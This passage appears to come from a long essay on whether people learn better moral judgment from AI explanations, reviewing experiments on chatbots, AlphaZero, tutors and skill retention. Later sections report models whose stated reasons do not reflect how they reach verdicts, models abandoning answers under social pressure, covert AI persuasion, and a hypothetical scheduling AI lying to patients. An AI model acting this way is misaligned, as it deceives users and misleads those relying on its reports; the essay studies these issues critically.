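
| Chatbot | Leaning | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
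| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it had argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, people kept 72% of the gain in rule-based leaning and 81% of the gain in outcome-based leaning. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalized the arguments and weren't just going along with the chatbot. The result does count against mere politeness, since the last test didn't involve a chatbot. But in the terms of the teaching test, this was a delayed test on taught cases. Participants had already discussed every one of those dilemmas, so some may have remembered the verdicts they reached.

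Both groups kept most of what they had learned from their chatbots. One chatbot made people more likely to condemn an officer who breaks a finger to save a hundred people, and the other made them more likely to approve. At most one group can have moved towards the right verdict on any such case, so lasting change isn't by itself evidence of improvement.

A defender of the chatbots could reply that the two leanings are separate, so each group may have learned to take seriously something it had neglected. There is something in this, because both groups may have improved on the pointless harms. Rearranging the formulas gives the share of each kind that a person rejects:

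R(pointless) = U + (1 − U) × D

R(useful) = (1 − U) × D

A person who starts with a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 will reject about 7 of 10 pointless harms. She will reject about 8 if the rule-based chatbot raises her D to 0.7 or if the outcome-based chatbot raises her U to 0.6. But she will reject about 4 of 10 useful harms after talking to the rule-based chatbot and about 2 after talking to the outcome-based one. The published leanings are standardized, so nobody can recover the real shares from them, but the pattern should be similar.

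Almost everyone would agree that it is wrong to break a finger over a bicycle, so the pointless harms are nearly settled cases. An experimenter who scored only those could find that both chatbots had improved people's judgment equally, even though they had taught opposite views about disputed cases. That gain would show that people had become more careful about harm, but not which chatbot to trust about the bomb.

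### Eleven new policies

Lyu and colleagues' second experiment tested whether the change spread to questions the chatbots had not discussed. They assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or no chatbot. After judging the 20 dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and torturing terrorists during interrogation. They rated their agreement with each policy from 1 to 7, and how likely they would be to vote for it.

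The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based leaning, which in turn lowered their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The significant drops in agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points. The outcome-based chatbot strengthened people's outcome-based leaning, but this had no significant effect on their view of any policy.

These figures come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The analysis multiplies how far the chatbot moved people's rule-based leaning, compared with the group that had no chatbot, by how much people's agreement differed for each additional unit of that leaning. The first number was 0.63. For a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion, the product was −0.52, so the second number must have been about −0.83.

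The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, so they can be fairly confident that the chatbot caused the change in leaning, but they couldn't randomly assign the leanings themselves. People with a strong rule-based leaning may dislike abortion for other reasons, such as their religion, in which case the second number would overstate the effect of a change in leaning. The product also doesn't measure the difference in average support between the two groups, because the chatbot could have affected support in other ways. For example, it also weakened people's outcome-based leaning by 0.60. These results are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than comparing the groups' ratings of the policies would be.

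Even taken at face value, these effects don't look like better judgment. The policies raise very different moral questions, yet the analysis found that views moved in the same direction on all of them. A learner who had come to appreciate people's right to control their own bodies should have become more supportive of abortion rights and less supportive of compulsory organ donation. A learner who had become more firmly opposed to killing might turn against abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty, but would have no reason to oppose a ban on guns. The estimated effect was also larger for mandatory vaccination (−0.44) than for torture (−0.31), although a rule against harming people applies much more obviously to torture.

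This resembles the imitator who hears an AI condemn three people and becomes stricter with everyone. Lyu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They had predicted that the rule-based chatbot would make people wary of taking part in anything morally risky, and approving a new policy feels riskier than leaving things alone. All 11 proposals were for new policies, so a general reluctance to act would lower support for each one. Asking half the participants about repealing the same policies would test this. Someone who had learned a reason to oppose a gun ban should support repealing it, while someone who had only become more cautious would oppose the repeal too.

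The outcome-based chatbot's lack of effect is harder to interpret because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be. One participant might have turned against gun restrictions because she expected them to leave people defenceless, and another might have come to support them because he expected fewer shootings. Those changes would cancel out in the average even if both people were applying what they had learned. An experiment with settled cases would avoid this problem by stating the consequences.

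### Better discussions, but similar decisions

An AI might also help people reason without supplying a verdict. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) looked at the quality of people's discussion as well as their decisions. They asked 217 university students how a self-driving car should behave if it had to sacrifice either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The options were to save the pedestrians, save the passenger or let chance decide. The students answered alone, discussed the question online for ten minutes in groups of three, and then answered alone again.

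In some groups the third member was secretly GPT-5, playing either a supportive teammate who looked for agreement or a contrarian who questioned everything. Fewer than three in ten students in those groups detected it. The average student included a reason or qualification in 86% of their claims with a supportive AI, compared with 76% in groups of three humans and 77% with a contrarian AI. The difference between the supportive AI groups and the human groups was statistically significant, but only narrowly.

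The students' final decisions changed much less. About a fifth of them switched, and the type of group had no reliable effect on switching or on how complex their written justifications were afterwards. These results are a reason not to judge an AI teacher by how well people reason while working with it. A supportive teammate may make people comfortable enough to explain themselves, which is possibly useful, but the explanations could be ones they already had.

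The students may have learned something even if their decisions didn't change. Someone who chose to save the pedestrians both before and after the discussion might have come to understand why the passenger has a claim too. She could then judge better in a case where the car had to either injure the pedestrians slightly or kill the passenger. Jin and colleagues gave students the same dilemma both times, and they recommend that later studies test whether the benefits last and transfer.

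### Open lessons and hidden influence

The studies so far had people concentrate on a moral question for several minutes. In ordinary life, people mostly use chatbots for other things, so any moral influence would come in passing. An experiment on politics suggests that this makes a large difference. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, and the other was an ordinary chatbot. Some users of the ordinary chatbot then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

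Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's views by 0.034 of a standard deviation. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert political chatbot may have done so badly because it had to wait for its users to mention an economic policy, which many may seldom have done. Secrecy is probably not the reason, since the chatbot in Hong Kong also hid its purpose and still changed people's ratings after five minutes on each case. Openness may even weaken persuasion when the amount of conversation is similar. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy questions on which chatbots had previously proved persuasive, and estimated that disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect on every one.

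The teaching test resembles the single open conversation, because learners sit down with the AI to discuss a case. A good result would therefore show what an AI can teach people who want a lesson, but it would show little about whether using the same AI to plan holidays and write emails improves or worsens people's moral judgment. Karthik Tadepalli makes a broader version of this point about persuasion in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in experiments, citing *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which AI moved people's views on policy about 5 points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. But he argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects in the real world.

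How people behave in the conversation probably matters too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in trying to change it.

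Someone who sees no point in objecting is easier to persuade, but if Hills is right that moral understanding takes practice, they are also harder to teach because they get less practice. An AI teacher could counteract this by asking for objections before giving its own view, and experimenters could count how many each learner raises.

### Accuracy on new moral cases

No published study appears to have measured how accurately people judge new moral cases after an AI has explained its judgments on others. The experiments on moral questions have each covered another part of the teaching test.

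| Study | Compared reasons with a bare recommendation | Asked about something the AI had not discussed | Asked again weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Landes and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Tamura and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Teng and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | No | No | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | No | Yes | No |
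| Jin and colleagues | No | No | No |

No study has yet combined the first two columns, so it is unknown whether an AI's moral reasons help people with new cases any more than its bare verdicts do. None of these studies scored people's answers against an independent standard either. They mostly used dilemmas that divide people, which is sensible for studying influence because people can move in both directions, but it left no standard for scoring the answers.

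Research on conspiracy theories shows why that matters, because there the experimenters know what is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, which was instructed to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others. The AI changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Compared with participants whose AI debunked the theory, those whose AI promoted it rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. If the researchers had measured only how far people's beliefs moved, or how much they liked the conversation, they would have counted the misleading AI as a success.

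Truth had some advantages. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the misleading conversations. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Developers could similarly instruct a moral adviser to offer only sound moral reasons. But the AI would have to decide which reasons were sound, so the instruction would help only if its moral judgment was already good.

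## What people retain from AI when answers can be checked

Chess, cancer diagnosis and school mathematics have answers that can be checked, so researchers can measure whether people judge better after they stop using an AI that helped them. Some of the AIs in these studies also perform far better than any human, and the same might be true of a moral AI worth learning from.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

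Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any grandmaster, but it doesn't explain its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted some of the ideas behind those moves and tried to teach them to people.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with continuations it had considered and rejected. At every step, AlphaZero's neural network represents the position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, that would stand for a concept:

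minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. Multiplying the matching entries of v and z and adding the products gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. The condition requires the chosen continuation to score at least as high as the rejected one throughout. Keeping ‖v‖₁, the total size of v's entries, small keeps the concept simple.

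The researchers then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first chose the same move as the full version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked its moves on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games. The grandmasters therefore saw only a small selection of AlphaZero's ideas, chosen partly because they were teachable.

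Four grandmasters each solved 12 or 16 puzzles about three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles before solving the same number of new puzzles about the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

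Four chess players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 52 afterward. All four improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group solved the same puzzles without studying the calculations, so the second set may just have been easier.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's position, before retreating. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained why the provocation helped, although AlphaZero had supplied only moves. This grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles about that concept but later solved two of the four new ones.

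We can't tell from the scores whether the grandmasters understood AlphaZero's moves or only imitated them. Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so they measured agreement with the teacher, as in the student-teacher formula. After a dozen examples, a grandmaster might have learned only to look for a quiet move that seems unnatural.

This matters less in chess than it would in ethics, because chess has an outside check. AlphaZero's moves win games, and researchers could test whether players who learn from it win more games too. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which professional Go players made better unaided decisions in tournaments after observing a superhuman AI's moves.

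### A strategy that outlasted the machines

If people have learned something from a machine, they should be able to pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. Participants made ten moves through a network in which each link won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, and just one of 600 participants in 15 all-human populations discovered the strategy. A computer program found it after a few minutes of training.

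In 15 other populations, the first of five generations had five people and three such programs. Each person in a later generation chose one player from the previous generation, watched how that player solved a network, and then solved new ones. In 9 of the 15 populations, people still used the strategy in the final generation, three generations after the last people who could learn directly from a program.

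Every network was different, so people could not succeed by remembering moves. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% of people also wrote that they had accepted losses on purpose. The researchers did not show these notes to the next generation, so each person who described the strategy had worked it out from someone else's moves. But the new networks were all the same kind of puzzle, and the strategy can be stated in one sentence. A moral reason that competes with other reasons would probably be harder to pass on.

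### Giving the answer or only the reason

In both experiments, people learned from moves without any explanation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that whether explanations help people learn depends on whether the AI also gives the answer.

Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient like fat. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. Participants answered the first question about each fact alone, the second with an AI's help and the third alone. The researchers simulated the AI and made its answers always correct, but told participants that it sometimes made mistakes.

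The table gives each gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Someone who improved from 60% to 70% would have gained 10 of a possible 40 points, or 0.25. The last column covers questions that participants answered without AI, after which they learned only whether their answer was right.

| What the AI provided | Gain with the AI | Gain later, alone | Gain later, without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
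| A recommendation and an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after participants had given their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People made better decisions while they had any of the three kinds of help, but only the explanation without a recommendation reliably taught them anything. To use it, they had to work out for themselves which meal it supported. A replication with new participants gave the same result.

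Gajos and Mamykina tested each kind of help in a separate experiment, so they did not directly compare the explanation alone with the explanation plus a recommendation. The screen also drew attention to the explanation in one case and to the recommended answer in the others, which may account for part of the difference. Participants answered the final question only minutes after receiving the help.

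If the result applies to moral questions, people who read an explanation without a verdict should learn more than people who read both. But moral explanations often reveal the verdict. Anyone who reads that the doctor's lie "took from the patient decisions that only she could make" can tell that the AI disapproves. A better equivalent of the avocado fact would be "The patient had not yet decided where to spend her last weeks," which would leave the learner to work out why that matters.

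Asking people for their own answer first did not help them learn. Responding to the learner's likely mistake may help more. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) supports contrasting the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given. In the doctor's case, an AI could explain why kindness might not excuse the lie, since many learners may think it does.

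However, an AI's answers don't always prevent learning. In two experiments by He and colleagues, 576 medical trainees learned to recognize lung cancer on scans. The answer key was unusually reliable because laboratory examination after surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed that the other growths were benign. The AI marked the growth, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It was correct on 25 of the 30 test scans.

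In the first experiment, trainees who had studied ten cases with the AI's annotations later diagnosed 71.0% of new scans correctly on their own, compared with 67.8% for trainees who had studied the same cases without the annotations. In the second, trainees who had used the AI for 15 scans got 87.7% of the next 15 right without it, compared with 77.8% for those who had worked alone throughout.

These trainees learned even though they could see the AI's estimate, possibly because they used it on 15 scans, whereas people in the nutrition study had AI help only once for each fact. The researchers also offered prizes for accuracy, and trainees had to look at the scan whatever the AI estimated. They did not just copy the AI, since they disagreed with 76% of its wrong diagnoses but only 14% of its right ones.

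Trainees in another group saw the location of the growth and the probability of cancer during their lesson, but not the list of features. They later got 82.4% right on their own, which was also better than the 77.8% scored by trainees taught without AI. So people can learn from an AI's answers alone if they see enough of them, which is why the teaching test needs a verdict-only group.

### What learners do with the help

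People can use the same AI very differently. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 132 people put six objects in order by reasoning from clues. In the middle part of the experiment, some could ask an AI to reveal the positions of one or three objects, but the AI gave no reasons.

People who had asked the AI for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on their own, on average. People who had started at the same level but never used the AI placed 4.99 and worked faster. Those who had asked for help less often did about as well as similar people who had not used the AI. Participants chose how often to ask, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways, such as being less interested in the puzzles. Among people whose AI revealed three positions, those who started out weaker asked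 for help more often. They were also slightly more confident than the stronger participants that they had found a strategy.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people said to an AI. In the main comparison, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with advice from GPT-5.5, then two more endings alone. Another 100 people played all three alone. The researchers gave the AI the best next move each time so that its advice could be consistently good.

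People who played with the AI finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those who played without it. In later games without the AI, their lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Among people who had used the AI, those who scored higher with it tended to score somewhat lower without it (correlation −0.31).

The conversations may explain why. People who often asked for the next move did better with the AI (a correlation of 0.38) but worse without it (−0.22). People who often described their own thinking did no better with the AI, but they did better later (0.36). One participant asked "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won narrowly, and averaged 24 discs alone. Another, who described the AI as not helpful, asked whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones. That participant lost badly with 19 discs but then averaged 36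 alone, among the best results.

Li and colleagues did not tell anyone how to talk to the AI, so their results don't prove that thinking aloud causes learning. Attentive players may both think aloud more and learn more. An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of learners to explain their reasoning before each AI reply. It would be worth doing with moral cases, since Hills thinks people need practice to develop moral understanding.

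Unrestricted access to AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use any chatbot, and about two thirds of those did. The students allowed to use one scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

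The lasting benefits seem to have gone mostly to students who asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they wrote alone. Here too, students chose how to use the AI. The multiple-choice tests mostly measured knowledge of the subject, and ethics courses improve knowledge much more than judgment.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, but results varied widely. High-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more problems during practice, then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it. Giving students ChatGPT while they studied Esperanto had no clear effect in another trial. If an AI's moral explanations raised accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations,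 an experiment would need about 650 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the gain.

### Trials of AI tutors

A tutor is supposed to make students do some of the thinking themselves. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, in five British schools. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong, they received a written hint or chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

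| Help after a mistake | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils who talked to a human tutor did 26 percentage points better than those given a hint when they retried the same question, but only 4.5 points better on the next topic. An AI that helps people reach the right verdict on a case they were taught could likewise help them much less on new cases.

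Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next topic than pupils with human tutors, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Human tutors also changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, often because its questions were making the pupil impatient. The result is therefore for an AI working with an experienced teacher and may not apply to an AI alone.

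Two trials from September 2026 were also favourable. *StudentBench*, which compared 13 AI tutors, found that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 of a standard deviation higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group.

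AI has had opposite effects on mathematics students in different countries. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where researchers randomly chose some of 48 mathematics classrooms to use Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers led the lessons, and scores rose by 0.26 of a standard deviation. In Turkey, high-school students did worse after practising with ordinary GPT-4. The Turkish experiment also tested a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and Li and colleagues report that such hints avoided much of the harm.

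The two trials differed in too many ways for a comparison to show why their results differed. But the results with hints in the Turkish trial suggest that students learn less when an AI will solve the problems for them. Teachers in Sierra Leone may have prevented this by leading the lessons.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

An AI that gives correct answers can also leave people worse at a task if its explanations are incorrect. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people work with an AI and found that incorrect explanations caused harm even when the advice was correct. The task was to recognize architectural styles, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), and people who had read incorrect explanations were worse at it when they later worked without the AI.

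Suppose an AI correctly identifies a cathedral as Gothic but explains that Gothic buildings have round arches. A learner who believes this will get the cathedral right and then call the next Romanesque church Gothic. The AI that condemned the doctor's lie only because hospital rules forbid it would mislead people about new cases in a similar way.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cautions that wrong explanations may affect people's trust in an AI as well as their understanding. That is a good reason to doubt results from people who still have the AI's help. It is less of a problem for the later results, because people were then working without the AI.

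Researchers therefore cannot judge how well an AI teaches by how often it is right, even where they know every correct answer. They also cannot count on learners to spot its mistakes. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, explanations tended to make people repeat the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

### What moral questions lack

Some of these findings should apply to moral lessons. Someone who asks an AI only for its next verdict will probably learn as little about ethics as the player who kept asking "now?" learned about Othello. But the studies also relied on things that moral questions mostly lack, such as answers that can be checked.

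*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see when people working with an AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. They tended to do so when they received both explanations and feedback on their answers. When they received explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse than whichever performed better alone. The paper suggests that feedback lets people learn when to rely on the AI.

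Experimenters could give some feedback on settled cases in a moral lesson. If a learner condemned the husband who planned a surprise party, they could tell her that nearly everyone thinks he did nothing wrong. She might then notice she had misunderstood the reason about taking away people's decisions. The comparison groups would need the same feedback, or the experimenters might credit the AI with what the feedback taught. This wouldn't help with the case of the man with dementia, because nobody can tell the learner which verdict is correct.

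The cancer and nutrition experiments show that people can learn without feedback. But in both, the AI was usually or always right, and the researchers could confirm this with an answer key. An AI with bad moral judgment could teach its mistakes in the same way, and learners would have nothing like a scan result to check them against.

Moral questions also lack an agreed score. In the network game, people could see how many points their possible teachers had earned, and 90% of those who could choose a machine did. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations that chose teachers at random, the machines' advantage did not last. Without points to compare, people may choose a moral teacher who writes well or agrees with them, so a good moral reason could disappear even if everyone were able to learn it.

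Finally, moral mistakes are often hard to see. A chess player who misuses an idea loses games, and people doing the logic puzzles saw the correct order after every attempt. But a doctor who has learned a bad reason for lying to patients may keep doing so for thirty years. The patients who believe him won't complain, and he may take their calm as evidence that he was right.

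## From a passed test to trust in the AI

Suppose an AI passes the test. People who studied its explanations judge new cases better than people who read only its verdicts, and the improvement lasts for weeks and extends to cases quite unlike the ones they studied. A hospital committee then asks the AI whether to give antibiotics to the man with dementia who had refused them in advance, and it answers that the doctors should treat him. The test result gives the committee some reason to listen, but the test used other cases and measured the AI's explanations more directly than its verdicts.

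### Cases beyond what people can learn

An AI can earn credit on the test only for reasons that learners can follow. An AI that judges slightly better than people can probably teach them most of what it knows, but the greatest advantages of one that judges far better may come from reasons nobody can follow. DeepMind's chess researchers discarded nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts because even an earlier version of the program couldn't learn them. A moral AI might similarly weigh forty considerations about the man with dementia when a person can keep only five in mind. It could pass by teaching those five, and nobody would have tested how well it handles the other thirty-five.

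People might learn harder reasons in stages, as students learn algebra before calculus. They could learn why the doctor's lie was wrong, then when a promise to one's future self is binding, and only later discuss dementia. But if 80% of learners master each stage, only 33% remain after five, and they may be the people who agree with the AI most readily. An error in the second stage could also make a false conclusion look obvious by the fifth, when everyone who can follow the argument has learned from the AI. A panel that never saw the AI could check the early stages but might not understand the later ones.

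Another possibility is to first test specialists, such as clinical ethicists, who may follow reasons that other people can't. The philosopher Robert Howell points out in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012) that science already works this way. At the highest levels, only a few experts can evaluate one another, and everyone else reasonably relies on them. Testing specialists would allow harder cases, but only those where the specialists can follow the AI's reasons. It also requires knowing who the specialists are. Since raters in *Discerning What Matters* did not prefer philosophers' analyses to lay people's, specialists should probably qualify by judging settled cases in their field well.

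The committee could instead treat the pass as the start of a track record. Howell's answer to the credentials problem is that a good judge of one range of questions can use that judgment to check an adviser, then defer to the adviser on other questions. The committee might be confident in its own judgment about consent and honesty, see that the AI does well on those questions, and then rely on it for questions about dementia.

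Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, relay an example of a track record that can be checked without independently known right answers. A man often reacts in anger in ways he condemns once he is calm. After a couple of days, he comes to endorse his friend's immediate reactions, so when he is angry, he has reason to trust his friend. The committee could likewise compare the AI's immediate verdicts with those its members reach after a week of discussion. A good match would show that the AI quickly reaches the verdicts they would reach slowly, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't show that its moral judgment is better than theirs.

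Of these approaches, only relying on a track record can be used when nobody can follow the AI's reasons, and it works only if good judgment in one area carries over to others. Experimenters could check this by testing 20 AIs on both medical cases and family quarrels. If the AIs that pass one test usually pass the other, a pass is evidence of a fairly general ability. If the results are unrelated, the committee should trust an AI only on the kind of case it was tested on. The 0.56 probability of better judgment in the earlier example applies only to cases like those in the test.

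### Explanations that play no part in the verdict

An AI may give excellent reasons that played no part in how it reached its verdict. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of this in 13 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered six dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. The researchers used three kinds of instructions and collected three answers for each, more than 600 in all. Another language model then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning.

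That model placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles. Only about 20% of people typically reason at those stages. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models learn from training to talk like mature moral thinkers without developing as people do, which they call "moral ventriloquism". In most models, the chosen action fitted the stated reasons fairly well. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave principled justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

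This is weak evidence about what caused the verdicts. Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people can justify the same choice at different stages. One person might refuse to steal food for fear of prison, and another out of respect for property rights. So a choice by itself probably does not belong to a stage. Even a perfectly consistent model could have reached its verdict in some other way. Kasat and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier studies, which found that models' step-by-step explanations often did not reflect how the models had reached their answers.

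A model's verdict may depend on what its user seems to want to hear. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, June 2026) reports an experiment with nine models and 972,000 responses. The models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The researchers then asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured one of the options, without giving a reason. The table shows the average results for the most strongly worded pressure.

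| Questions | Right before any pressure | Gave up a right answer under misleading pressure | Corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, the models changed their answers more often when pushed towards the right one, but on moral questions the direction of the pressure made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the rate of change on moral questions to about 51% in both directions. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered it to about 17% in both directions, so it reduced changes for the better as well as for the worse.

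The moral result has a serious weakness. The models' original moral answers matched the answer key no better than guessing, which would score 50% on questions with two options. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%. This is surprising and may mean the questions or the key were flawed. If the key doesn't identify the better answers, there is no reason to expect models to move towards it more readily than away from it. The study is therefore better evidence that models' moral verdicts change easily than that models can't tell good corrections from bad ones. The amount of change under misleading pressure ranged from 10.4% for one model to 68.2% for another.

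Kim and Flanigan also examined 500 answers in which a model had reasoned step by step and then given in to misleading pressure. The model had reached the right answer in its reasoning before giving the wrong one in 34.8% of the factual answers, but in only 16.0% of the moral answers. In 81.6% of the moral answers, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, so a reader would have seen an argument for the new verdict and no sign of the old one.

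A learner can use a good reason whatever produced the AI's verdict, but the committee wants to rely on the verdict itself, so what produced it matters a great deal. Suppose an AI explains that the lie was wrong because it took decisions away from the patient, but its verdicts depend on whether anyone is likely to complain. The two usually go together, since people complain when others make decisions for them. But a man with severe dementia is unlikely to complain, so the AI's verdict on him could be worthless even though its explanations have taught hundreds of people well.

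Experimenters can look for this problem by scoring the AI's verdicts on the held-out cases. They can also give its stated reasons to people who haven't seen its verdicts, and ask them what verdicts those reasons imply. If these people do better than the AI, the committee should use the reasons and ignore the AI's verdicts. Before relying on any verdict, the committee should also ask the AI the same question twice more, once after telling it that most doctors disagree with its verdict and once after telling it that most agree.

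### From good teaching to good conduct

An AI that teaches and judges well may still act badly. Driver divides moral expertise into analysis, judgment and practice, which means acting well. Passing the test is evidence of skill at analysis and, less directly, of good judgment. It is hardly evidence about practice, because the AI only discussed cases.

Explaining what is right differs from doing it, as with the philosophy professors who condemn eating meat but eat it about as much as their colleagues. Lazar calls these two abilities analytical and practical competence. An AI that only gives advice has few chances to act, but one that runs a hospital's appointments might explain perfectly why patients should hear the truth and then, because it has instructions to keep the clinic full, falsely tell them that there is no earlier slot. To detect this, the hospital would have to check what the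 AI tells patients against the actual schedule.

### The case for deferring

If the AI's lessons work, people need the AI less, because they can judge more questions for themselves, such as whether a doctor may lie. They still need it for questions on which the lessons didn't help enough. On those questions, even people who have understood the AI's reasons might be right more often if they copied its verdicts.

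AI companies disagree about how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, while leaders at Meta and OpenAI have spoken out for human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will.

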